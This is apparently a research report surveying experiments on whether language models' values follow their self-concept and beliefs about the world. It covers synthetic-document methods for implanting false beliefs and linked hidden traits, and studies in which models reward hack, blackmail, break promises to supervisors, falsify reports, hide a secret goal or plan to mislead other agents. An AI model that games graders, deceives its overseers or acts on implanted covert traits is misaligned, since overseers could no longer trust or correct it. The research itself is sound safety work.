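The model's concept of the Assistant includes what kind of thing the Assistant is, as well as its values. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, it completed the thought by giving the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model probably drew on what it had learned about AI systems in general. If the model's concept of an AI changed, the Assistant's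 values might change too, even without training on those values.

A change to a concept could alter what the Assistant's description means without changing the description itself. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, describes an AI system whose training gradually shifts its concept of honesty until convenient statements no longer count as dishonest. The system would still represent itself as honest, so asking it about its character would reveal nothing wrong.

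The two concepts can also conflict. Suppose a model represents the Assistant as a kind person who gives out lobster recipes, and then learns that lobsters suffer when cooks boil them alive. The model could conclude that the Assistant, being kind, would now recommend another method, or that the Assistant is less kind than it had seemed, since it helps with such recipes. Which conclusion it reaches would depend on how firmly it had learned each part of its picture of the Assistant, and on whether further training taught it more about the Assistant's kindness or about its recipes.

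## Does behaviour follow what a model is taught about itself?

A model can learn what the Assistant is like from descriptions as well as from examples of its replies. Pre-training data contains news stories, research papers and fiction about AI systems, and developers can add their own text. If an assistant's values depend on how the model represents the Assistant, such descriptions alone should change its behaviour. This would be *out-of-context learning*, in which a model acts on information from its training documents that is not in the prompt, without having been trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

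Suppose a developer wants an assistant to stop recommending a herbal tea that damages the liver. Training documents could state that the Assistant never recommends this tea, and the model could imitate that behaviour. They could instead describe the Assistant as a character who checks the medical evidence before recommending anything, and the model would have to infer what that character would do about the tea. Or they could state only that the tea damages the liver, without mentioning the Assistant. The assistant would then stop recommending the tea because it already avoids harming people and has now learned that the tea is harmful.

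These routes imply different things about how a model stores its values. Imitation requires only a switch that links the Assistant to a particular behaviour. Inference about the Assistant is what we would expect if the value belongs to the character. Using a fact to pursue an existing value requires a mechanism that draws on the model's current beliefs, whether the value is read directly from concepts or belongs to the character. The routes should also produce different results in experiments.

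| Test | Imitation | Inference about the Assistant | Use of a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation resembles none in the documents | No change | Change, if the described character would act differently there | Change, if the fact matters there |
| The documents describe only a personality | No change | Change | No change |
| The documents describe only the outside world | No change | No change | Change |

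### A chatbot that answers in German

In *Taken out of context*, an early demonstration of out-of-context learning, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training data contained no examples of either chatbot's responses. The test prompt named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question, such as what the weather was like, and the model passed if it replied in German.

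The models failed when the training data contained only one wording of each description. Accuracy stayed near 0% even when that wording was repeated. The models succeeded once the data included 300 paraphrases of each description. Even when paraphrases made up only a tenth of the data, accuracy was clearly above the 2% that GPT-3 scored without the training. Perhaps a model that sees one sentence many times learns only to repeat it, whereas varied wordings lead it to encode what they have in common. Examples of other chatbots carrying out their tasks raised accuracy further but weren't necessary. Larger models also did better.

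A harder test required the models to combine two facts. Some documents said that a company called Latent AI made Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only the company, and the models couldn't write out any reasoning before replying. Even with paraphrases, they succeeded only partially.

These experiments show imitation but can't establish either of the other routes. Answering in German served no value the models already had, and Pangolin had no wider personality from which they could infer anything. The prompt also made clear whose answer the models should give, so they didn't have to treat the description as being about themselves.

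Berglund and colleagues illustrate the gap by imagining that the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, but he won't look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, documents about AI systems should affect an assistant only if the model connects the Assistant with the systems they describe.

### Implanting a belief with invented documents

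*Synthetic document fine-tuning* also relies on varied wording, but on a much larger scale. Rowan Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used a version of it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting background and likely consequences. A language model lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and proposes ideas for each type. It then writes, criticises and revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the chat model to predict the text, as in pre-training. They also put a short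 tag at the start of each synthetic document but didn't train the model to predict it. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions.

A model might learn to repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of each belief in three ways:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it indirectly. They asked for code to control a smart oven, for example, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
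- *Robustness* is whether the belief survives scrutiny. In one test, the prompt warned the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.
- *Internal similarity* is whether the claim's activations look like those of statements the model already took to be true, according to simple classifiers and sparse autoencoders.

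By these measures, many of the implanted beliefs were deep. The model used them in its work and estimates, and it often defended them in the debates. Asserting a claim in the prompt also affected the model's work, but the model tended to abandon the claim when challenged. A method that edits individual facts directly in the network did badly on nearly every measure.

Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile than plausible ones, and their activations differed from those of genuine knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Different tasks therefore drew on different information about whether the law was true. A value that depended on such a belief could change in some situations and stay the same in others.

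In the oven code example, the model used a fact to pursue an existing aim. The synthetic documents looked like articles and textbooks, not programming tasks, and the model applied the false temperature in order to write a program that worked. But the aim here was only to do what the user asked. The result shows that implanted beliefs can guide action, but it doesn't establish that aversions, such as the aversion to harm, would respond to those beliefs in the same way.

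Beliefs about the Assistant are harder to test by asking, because models also learn stock answers about themselves. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced one such answer, the denial of consciousness, through the training of small open models. The denial was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the example dialogues used for post-training. Most of this trained self-description disappeared when Šekrst left out the formatting that marks an assistant's turn. When asked for its own diary, one trained model described a typical human day, although it could write like an AI when asked to play a fictional one.

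These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and their statements were about consciousness, not values. Still, a model's statements about itself can depend on the wording of its training dialogues and the format of the question, so its choices are better evidence of whether it has absorbed a description of the Assistant.

### Pre-training on text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the choices models made. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text, which includes a good deal about dangerous AI, and another on web text with most text that mentioned AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems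 behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions. They wrote none for the 1,503 held-out questions, which came from textbooks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, first for the base models and then after identical post-training.

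| Text about AI in pre-training | Base model, matching documents | Base model, held-out | Post-trained, matching documents | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Training on text about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points in the base model and by 22 points after post-training. The effect also persisted through about 730 million tokens of further training on programming and multiple-choice questions.

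A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the 45% baseline for ordinary web text could reflect uncertainty about what an AI would do as much as an expectation that it would behave badly. Text about misaligned AI can create such an expectation. When Tice and colleagues added such text only in the last stages of base training, misaligned choices rose to between 67% and 74% on the questions with matching documents.

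After post-training, models did not consistently behave like the AI they had read about. The model that had read about misaligned AI throughout pre-training ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when the same kind of text came late, the post-trained models chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary web text.

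The improvement on held-out questions can't come from a model copying the choice it has read about for that exact situation. The model could still be imitating a broader pattern, because both sets of questions concern the same few themes, such as deception and seeking power. The documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so the model could have learned a general account of how an AI reasons about these themes.

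Three other results suggest that the model inferred less about the Assistant's character than the main figures imply. Text about aligned AI hardly changed scores for the Big Five personality traits. It lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models on such traits. Stories about good AI characters had much less effect than the targeted documents. Some of these stories were public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, that the researchers had rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. A reader would infer a good character from such a story, but a model of this size may not apply that inference to a question about its own successor. Much of the text in fiction is also plot and scenery, so the comparison isn't a pure test of inference.

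In a variant that could have distinguished character from conduct more clearly, Tice and colleagues trained a model on stories they wrote about a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. When prompted to be this being, the model chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. This looks like a value that belongs to a character and appears when the model takes on that role. But the researchers had also filtered most text about AI out of this model's training data, which lowers misaligned choices by itself, so the stories may explain only part of the difference.

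The aligned documents didn't protect models from emergent misalignment. After training on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all four models gave broadly misaligned answers, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. This is compatible with the persona selection model, since many harmful replies could outweigh what the models had learned about the Assistant from the documents. The result would be harder to explain if the documents had given the models a firm aversion to harm that later training had to work against.

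The study is also limited because it used one training run for each condition and tested models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task. Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested similar documents in 2026 and found that the benefits often disappeared in more realistic tests or after training in reasoning.

### One trait brings out another

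In the Pangolin experiment, the prompt named the character. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would recognise a character from its conduct alone. They trained two open models, Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-OSS-20B, on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 synthetic documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits. The characters included Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships; Quanquer, an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity; and Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees.

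The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the traits, such as explaining science like a rubber duck. They tested for the other trait, in this example encouraging users to let their friendships lapse, with ten questions, sampling ten answers to each. The other trait never appeared after training on the documents alone or on the questions and answers alone. After training on both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character.

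The persona selection model readily explains this result, which can't be imitation triggered by a name or by a description in the prompt. The documents introduce a character who talks like a rubber duck and dislikes friendship. Training on rubber-duck answers makes it more probable that the Assistant is this character, so the model also becomes hostile to friendship. Consistent with this explanation, training on a similar but different trait rarely brought out the character's other trait. For example, Qwen models that had read about Quanquer stated an aim of conquering humanity in 10% of answers after training on an interest in chemistry and in none after training on an interest in AI. Across all three characters, the rate was at most 10% after training on such alternatives, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the matching trait.

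Some of this selectivity may come directly from the documents. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl included the rules that anything preferring a different animal also prefers a different tree and that general AI assistants have no such preferences. A model that learned these rules wouldn't need to infer them from a character. Documents about real AI systems rarely connect traits so explicitly, so the effect may be weaker for ordinary training data.

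A further experiment fits the character account less well. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a different character who, like Ducky, discourages friendships, but who also recommends whisky. No document connected whisky with the rubber-duck style. Yet after training on that style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to relevant questions. For the other two pairs of characters, the corresponding trait appeared in 71% and 100% of answers. If training had only taught the model that the Assistant was Ducky, it should not have made the model recommend whisky, which was the other character's trait. A chain of associations from the duck style to discouraging friendship to whisky would explain the result, but the model may instead have merged the two characters into one.

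The link appears without the second round of training. When the prompt told the model to show the first trait, the model also showed the second in 45% to 56% of answers on average. Steering along the direction for the first trait produced the second in 60% to 90% of answers at the most favourable layer and strength. This continued after the researchers removed the part of that direction that overlapped with the direction for the second trait. The two traits therefore have different directions in activation space, and the link between them probably arises in later computation, as the link between harm and refusal seems to.

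At least in these small experiments, the traits of a described character are linked, but later training can still change them individually. When the researchers first trained the model away from the second trait, training on the first no longer brought out the second.

### A belief that didn't change what the model learned

In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, documents created a link between traits that had no obvious connection before. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to break an existing link. Models that learn to reward hack (get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) can become broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting can prevent this, and Jose and Stastny tested whether giving the model documents that approve of the hacking beforehand could have the same effect.

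Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a valuable way for developers to find and repair flaws in their tests. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

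The documents had worked by the usual measures. Before the reinforcement learning, the model approved of reward hacking more than the original model did in all 11 evaluations, most of which followed Slocum and colleagues' tests of depth. It maintained this view when prompted to reconsider and when another model argued against it. It also judged actual examples of cheating from the reinforcement learning more favourably.

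Yet when this model learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been given the documents. Jose and Stastny combined ten measures into one misalignment score between 0 and 1. Eight were ratings of conversations with an automated auditor, and two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail or frame a colleague. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from the runs with documents only 1 time in 126. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

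Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons the researchers can't fully explain. Leaving this scenario out gives a fairer comparison, in which learning to hack raised the score from 0.265 to 0.298 without the documents and from 0.298 to 0.432 with them. The increase was about four times as large for the model that approved of hacking.

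If the model had relied on its stated belief while learning to hack, cheating would have been compatible with a well-meaning Assistant and therefore little evidence of malice. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents changed what the model expressed without breaking the association between reward hacking and misalignment that pre-training had presumably created. They suggest the documents may even have strengthened this association by discussing the two together.

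The content of the documents may also explain the result. In the example that Jose and Stastny reproduce, good AI systems find loopholes *and report them to their developers*. The reinforcement learning rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes and did not require it to report them. A model that had absorbed the documents could reasonably treat unreported cheating as a violation of the practice they describe, and so as evidence of a worse Assistant. The model approved of its own cheating when asked, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence is not decisive, because the approval it expressed may not be what guided its learning. Testing documents that approve of the exact cheating rewarded in training would help to settle whether this explanation is right.

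A second experiment showed that documents can influence what a model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor reward hacking alone made the model's moral reasoning much more consequentialist, but the two together did. Chloe Li and colleagues found something similar in 2026 with documents that linked unrelated traits, such as particular tastes in cheese and pro-American values.

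Jose and Stastny's main conclusion from this contrast is that, at this scale, documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. The two experiments also differ in other ways, though. One was meant to add a behaviour and the other to prevent one, and the documents against misalignment had to change the meaning of a concept the model already associated with many kinds of bad conduct. Jose and Stastny also tested only one model and one set of programming problems, and they acknowledge that more documents, or documents about the specific hacks, might have worked better.

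The important result for values is that the model approved of reward hacking, yet learning to do it still generalised to malice. Its concept of reward hacking had changed enough for it to defend the practice in an argument, but whatever connected the practice with malice had not changed. The cube-law model also gave different answers in different tasks, but that conflict was visible in its replies. For the reward-hacking model, every test of the belief before the reinforcement learning suggested that the belief was secure.

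None of these experiments isolates whether a model uses a fact to serve a moral value it already holds. Most of the documents describe how AI systems behave, so imitation or inference about the Assistant could explain any change. The cake temperature has nothing to do with the Assistant, but it matters only for doing the task well, not for a moral value. A better test would implant a belief about the outside world, such as who grades the model's answers or what its users want, and leave the Assistant's conduct out of the documents. If the model's behaviour then changed to serve what it already favoured, imitation couldn't explain it.

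## Does behaviour follow when beliefs about the world change?

The most direct test of whether a disposition depends on the world model is to change a relevant belief, leave the value alone, and see whether the behaviour changes. A model that refuses to help a poisoner should stop refusing once it believes the substance is harmless, unless the refusal operates independently of its beliefs about the substance.

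The closest experiments so far change what a model believes about who scores its work and what its users want.

### Opposite beliefs about what earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second disposition *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Both dispositions produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers used synthetic documents to teach models that the grader's rewards differ from what the developers want.

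Most of the disagreements were about Python style: whether to build a list with a one-line comprehension or a loop, whether to use single or double quotes, and whether a program should catch errors or stop when one occurs. None of these questions has a correct answer. The documents attributed preferences to four authorities: OpenAI's grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The researchers expected European Union law to matter least. Combining the four authorities with three style features and two possible preferences for each feature gave 24 sets of facts, each with about 4,600 documents.

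Højmark and colleagues taught only what each authority wanted, and none of these documents showed an AI system complying. This removes the simplest form of imitation, in which a model switches to comprehensions because the documents describe assistants doing so, not because of what anyone rewards.

Teaching one authority's preference at a time failed for a different reason. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using comprehensions. This made the measurement unreliable, since every authority seemed to have about the same influence. But the result is informative about how models store values, because the model acted on a fact it had inferred from what it learned, which a switch with a fixed trigger wouldn't do.

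The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader G prefers feature f and another authority D prefers the alternative, and a second copy to believe the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used the feature:

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

R is the share of programs that contain f, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure sensitive when a feature is already very common or very rare. Both copies read about both styles, so mentioning a style can't alone produce a gap.

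As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. In three other coding environments, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well.

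### What changed during training

The same test was then run on two models whose priorities nobody had set deliberately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them to reward hack by rewarding them for passing tests that they could tamper with. The table shows how much beliefs about the grader shifted the use of comprehensions, averaged over the three rival authorities.

| Model | Original | After training to reward hack |
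|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. If the training had taught only those tricks, beliefs about quotation marks and loops should not have mattered more afterwards.

Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. When users, leadership and European law conflicted with one another, the gaps changed comparatively little. Getting better at absorbing documents would alone have widened every gap, so it doesn't fully explain the shift towards the grader. Among the four coding environments from the earlier check,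 that shift was clear in two, including the short Python tasks, and smaller and less certain in the other two.

The last experiment used a feature with moral content. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, while others swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose whether to break the promise to finish the task.

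| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report to regulators.

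These documents described agents in situations much like the test, so the experiment is less clean than the one on coding style. But both sets of documents covered honest failure and covert success, and they differed in which authority wanted which outcome, so imitating the conduct alone would not explain the gap.

The late checkpoint's promise-keeping therefore depended heavily on a belief about what the grader rewards. That counts against honesty being stored separately, at least in this setting. However, a disposition to do *whatever the grader rewards* must depend on beliefs about the grader, whereas an aversion to harm need not depend on beliefs in this way. The early checkpoint's smaller gap could mean that its honesty was less conditional, or that it made less use of what it had read.

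### Beliefs about the people who use AI

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed a model's beliefs about people instead. They wrote four matched sets of documents from 1,625 realistic scenarios, such as a researcher using an assistant to survey a field. The sets differed in the motive they attributed to most users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing legitimate personal goals, or just finishing the task. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3 32B on each set.

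The models came to endorse the descriptions they had read. Each copy's own description of users scored as truer than the others along a direction that, in the original model, separates true from false statements about cities and translations. The model that had read about exploitative users, which Kumar and colleagues call the antisocial model, also reported less trust in people in general and rated the world as less good and less safe.

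The behavioural measure was a trust game. The model has $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. That amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. Sending money makes sense if the model expects a fair return, so its beliefs about people should affect the choice even if its values stay fixed. The table gives the average amounts the model sent after seeing a record of ten earlier exchanges.

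| Who decides the return | Earlier returns | Model taught that users help others | Model taught that users exploit others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | About $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | About $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model showed the most suspicion toward the group its documents had described, but would send money when a device decided the return. The change was selective rather than a general loss of generosity, which is roughly what one would expect if the model used its new beliefs about people.

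That explanation doesn't fully fit the numbers, though. A person and a device with the same record of poor returns are equally bad bets, so a model that was only maximizing its money should send little to either. Perhaps the antisocial model avoids being cheated by a person more strongly than it avoids losing money, or perhaps the word "person" now triggers distrust regardless of the record.

The models' choices also differed when their forecasts were similar. The two models expected nearly the same return, about $15, from a user of AI assistants with a generous record who was sent the full $10, yet one sent less than half as much as the other. In Olmo 3.1 32B, which Kumar and colleagues trained the same way, the antisocial model expected slightly more back from a stranger than the model taught that users help others ($13.2 against $12.6), but sent only a third as much ($1.1 against $3.4).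 If the models had chosen based on expected returns, those with similar forecasts should have sent similar amounts.

Other results suggest that the documents changed the model's values as well as its beliefs. The antisocial Qwen model attributed bad intentions to 78% of benign requests, while the other copies did so for at most 2%. It also helped more with malicious requests than the original model did and less with benign ones, whereas a well-meaning assistant that distrusted its users should become more careful with dangerous requests.

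Kumar and colleagues then placed one antisocial model among four original models in a simulated fishery. The lake held 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubled each month up to that limit, so five agents could catch 10 tons each indefinitely. The antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month. None of the 15 groups made the fish last a year, whereas 14 of 15 did when the fifth agent had read that users help others. The antisocial agent also privately planned to mislead its companions in every run. It was behaving like the exploitative people it had read about, since expecting others to overfish would give it a reason to overfish first but wouldn't explain the plans to mislead.

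The model hadn't simply copied descriptions of badly behaved assistants, because groups also collapsed when Kumar and colleagues used a second set of documents that suppressed such descriptions. Limiting the model's drift along the Assistant axis also left its beliefs and its transfers to other players almost unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't fully rule out a change of persona, and the model could still have picked up the character of the *users* it had read about. Either way, the experiment didn't hold the value fixed, so it shows that beliefs about people affect behaviour, but not that they do so through an unchanged value.

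### Do preferences follow facts or wording?

If a model's preferences depend on its world model, they should depend on what an outcome involves and not on how somebody phrases it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a spread σ, and fitted these to the choices:

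P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If kayaks have an average utility of 1 and horses 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak about 92% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better, and their choices were less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Linear formulas could also predict the utilities from the activations for a single outcome, and in larger models these predictions were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities. The activations therefore contain information about how much the model favours an outcome, but this doesn't show that the information causes the model's choices.

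Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same across seven languages, and when the researchers added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the question. The order of the options did matter when a model had no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to choose option A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet option B, regardless of which outcome was listed there. The researchers regard this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaged the results over both orders.

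Stability under translation rules out a reaction to particular words, but a model could still like the idea of a kayak regardless of the consequences of owning one. Two other results bear on this. In larger models, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average over individual candidates, weighted by their chances. The question didn't state those chances, so the model had to supply them. The utilities of intermediate steps, such as working hard, also fitted the utilities of the results they usually lead to. The fit was much worse with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

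This suggests that a model's preferences reflect how the world usually works. It doesn't show that they would change if the model learned that the world worked differently, since pre-training text could have taught the model to like hard work and promotion together.

Gilg and colleagues built on this method but changed the prompt while keeping the task the same. When they told the model that it adored cheese, it chose tasks about cheese more often, and readings along the preference vector closely predicted the shifts in its choices (a correlation of about 0.95). The readings also tracked such shifts when cheese was only the subject of a maths problem. A formula fitted to a separate text-analysis model predicted the original preferences less well, particularly on topics left out of the fitting, so the vector captures more than the content of the task.

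But the prompt changed the speaker's tastes, not a fact about cheese. A closer test would teach two copies of a model opposite claims about an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list, for example that a national carbon tax lowers emissions or that it raises them. If the copy taught that the tax lowers emissions valued it more, while both still valued lower emissions equally, the preference would depend on what the model believes the tax does.

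### When a new fact doesn't reach the decision

Suppose that the two copies valued the tax equally. One might conclude that the model stores its liking for carbon taxes separately from its beliefs about them. But the copies could also have learned the fact in a form that never reached the choice. A model can answer questions about a fact and still fail to recall it during a task, or recall it and fail to work out what follows. Roughly:

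observed change ≈ r · c · D

Here r is how often the model recalls the fact during the task, c is how often it then connects the fact with the decision, and D is how far its behaviour would change if it always did both. With invented figures of r = 0.3, c = 0.5 and D = 80 percentage points, the observed change would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 12 percentage points. A small experiment could easily miss a change of that size, even though the value depends almost entirely on the belief. If the value were stored separately from the belief, D would be zero.

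In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that documents reliably changed a model's answers to direct questions but often had no effect on its work. Results improved when they left out the tag and the ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used to stop models from bringing up implanted claims everywhere, but recall stayed low in some environments. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a new model's behaviour doesn't change, this may be because the model doesn't seek reward or only because the documents were poor.

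Beliefs about the grader moved the original Kimi K2.5 by only 2 points, perhaps because its values didn't involve the grader, or perhaps because documents about OpenAI's grader had little relevance to a model from another company. The same documents moved the reward-hacking version by 15 points, so they must have had some effect, but that shift is too small to show which explanation is right.

A second task that needs the same fact but involves no moral value would help test whether poor recall is the cause. If a model used what it had learned about carbon taxes to forecast emissions but not to choose between policies, poor recall would be a less likely explanation and a separately stored preference a more likely one. The two tasks would have to be similar in length and format, because Højmark and colleagues suspect that complex environments make recall less reliable.

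The opposite error can also occur when a fact affects much more than its subject, because we then can't tell which belief or value produced a change in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues' documents, for example, were about users of AI, but they also affected opinions of the whole world and the model's own honesty.

### Changing a belief is not revising a concept

None of these experiments revised a concept. The o3 checkpoints learned that the grader wanted something different, but not that "grader" meant something different. Kumar and colleagues taught models that most users exploit others, and left the concept of exploitation as it was. In terms of expected utility, the distinction is between the parts of one formula:

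expected utility of action a = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

A new belief changes P(s | a), the probability that action a leads to state s, while concept revision changes the list of states, so the utility function U may have no value for some of the new ones. De Blanc's agent would have a new belief about its four squares if it learned that the floor was slippery and a step to the right sometimes failed, but its discovery of a fifth square was a concept revision.

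A model could therefore pass every test in this section and still mishandle a revision to its concepts. New facts stated in familiar concepts might change how it applies a value, even if it couldn't apply that value after one of those concepts had split in two. Failing the tests supports a somewhat safer inference. If facts that the model demonstrably uses in similar tasks don't affect how it applies a value, a change in the concept probably won't either.

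Getting from one to the other would require an experiment that changes the categories. Højmark and colleagues' definition of "grader" suggests a candidate, because it covers the system that scores a model in training, the one that scores it in tests and the one that monitors it in use. Researchers could teach a reward-seeking model that the training scorer and the monitor are unrelated systems with opposite preferences, without indicating which is the real grader. They would first have to confirm that the model had learned the distinction, by asking it to sort new cases and by checking that its activations now separated the two systems. Its behaviour would then show whether the old value applied to one system, both or neither. Interchange patching along the new distinction could test whether the model used it in making its decision.

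Further training might also change a model's concepts unintentionally. Højmark and colleagues suggest that large amounts of reinforcement learning could reshape a model's representations until documents written in ordinary human terms no longer match them. A belief test would then become unreliable in exactly the situation that ontological crisis arguments describe, because researchers would be changing the model's beliefs about a concept it no longer used to make decisions.

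## Which arrangement makes values fragile when concepts change?

The experiments on beliefs left the models' concepts unchanged. One can predict how revising a concept would affect a value from how each arrangement works, then compare the prediction with measurements of how representations change during training.

### Kinds of revision

How a concept can change depends on what a concept is. diSessa and Sherin (1998) make this point about theories of learning in *What changes in Conceptual Change*, noting that if a concept is a set, it can split into two sets or join with another. This report distinguishes five kinds of revision.

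- *Refinement* adds distinctions within a concept that stays in use. A child who already knows what dogs are learns to tell spaniels from terriers.
- *Splitting* replaces one concept with two. A child may call things heavy both when they weigh a lot and when they weigh a lot for their size, until lessons on density separate the two ideas.
- *Merging* replaces two concepts with one. Someone who thought of ice and steam as different substances learns that both are water.
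- *Redefinition* moves a concept's boundary. When a country lowers the age of adulthood from 21 to 18, many teenagers become adults overnight.
- *Abandonment* removes a concept from use. Doctors no longer explain illness by an imbalance of four bodily fluids.

Refinement and splitting both turn one category into several. According to the reference article *Learning CONCEPTUAL CHANGE*, refinement adds subcategories and leaves the general category in place. After a split, such as the one that separates weight from density, the old concept looks incoherent and has no role in the new theory. A value attached to the original category can therefore still refer to it after a refinement, but not after a split.

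*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives an example of how the concept of consent could split into explicit approval and free choice. An AI system might obtain a user's explicit approval by manipulating the user, which may undermine the user's free choice. The paper distinguishes this from an ordinary shift in the data, which developers can in principle correct by retraining. Retraining could help here too, but only after someone had decided which kind of consent the new examples should reward.

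In a neural network, a concept's representation can also change while the concept still applies to the same things. Similarly, switching a thermometer from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change the temperature, but an alarm set to sound at 100 will now sound at 100°C instead of 100°F.

### What each revision does to a value

srconstantin (2015), in *What’s a good ontology?*, gives a simple formula that can serve as a model of a concept-read value:

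value of a situation = Σ Vᵢ · fᵢ

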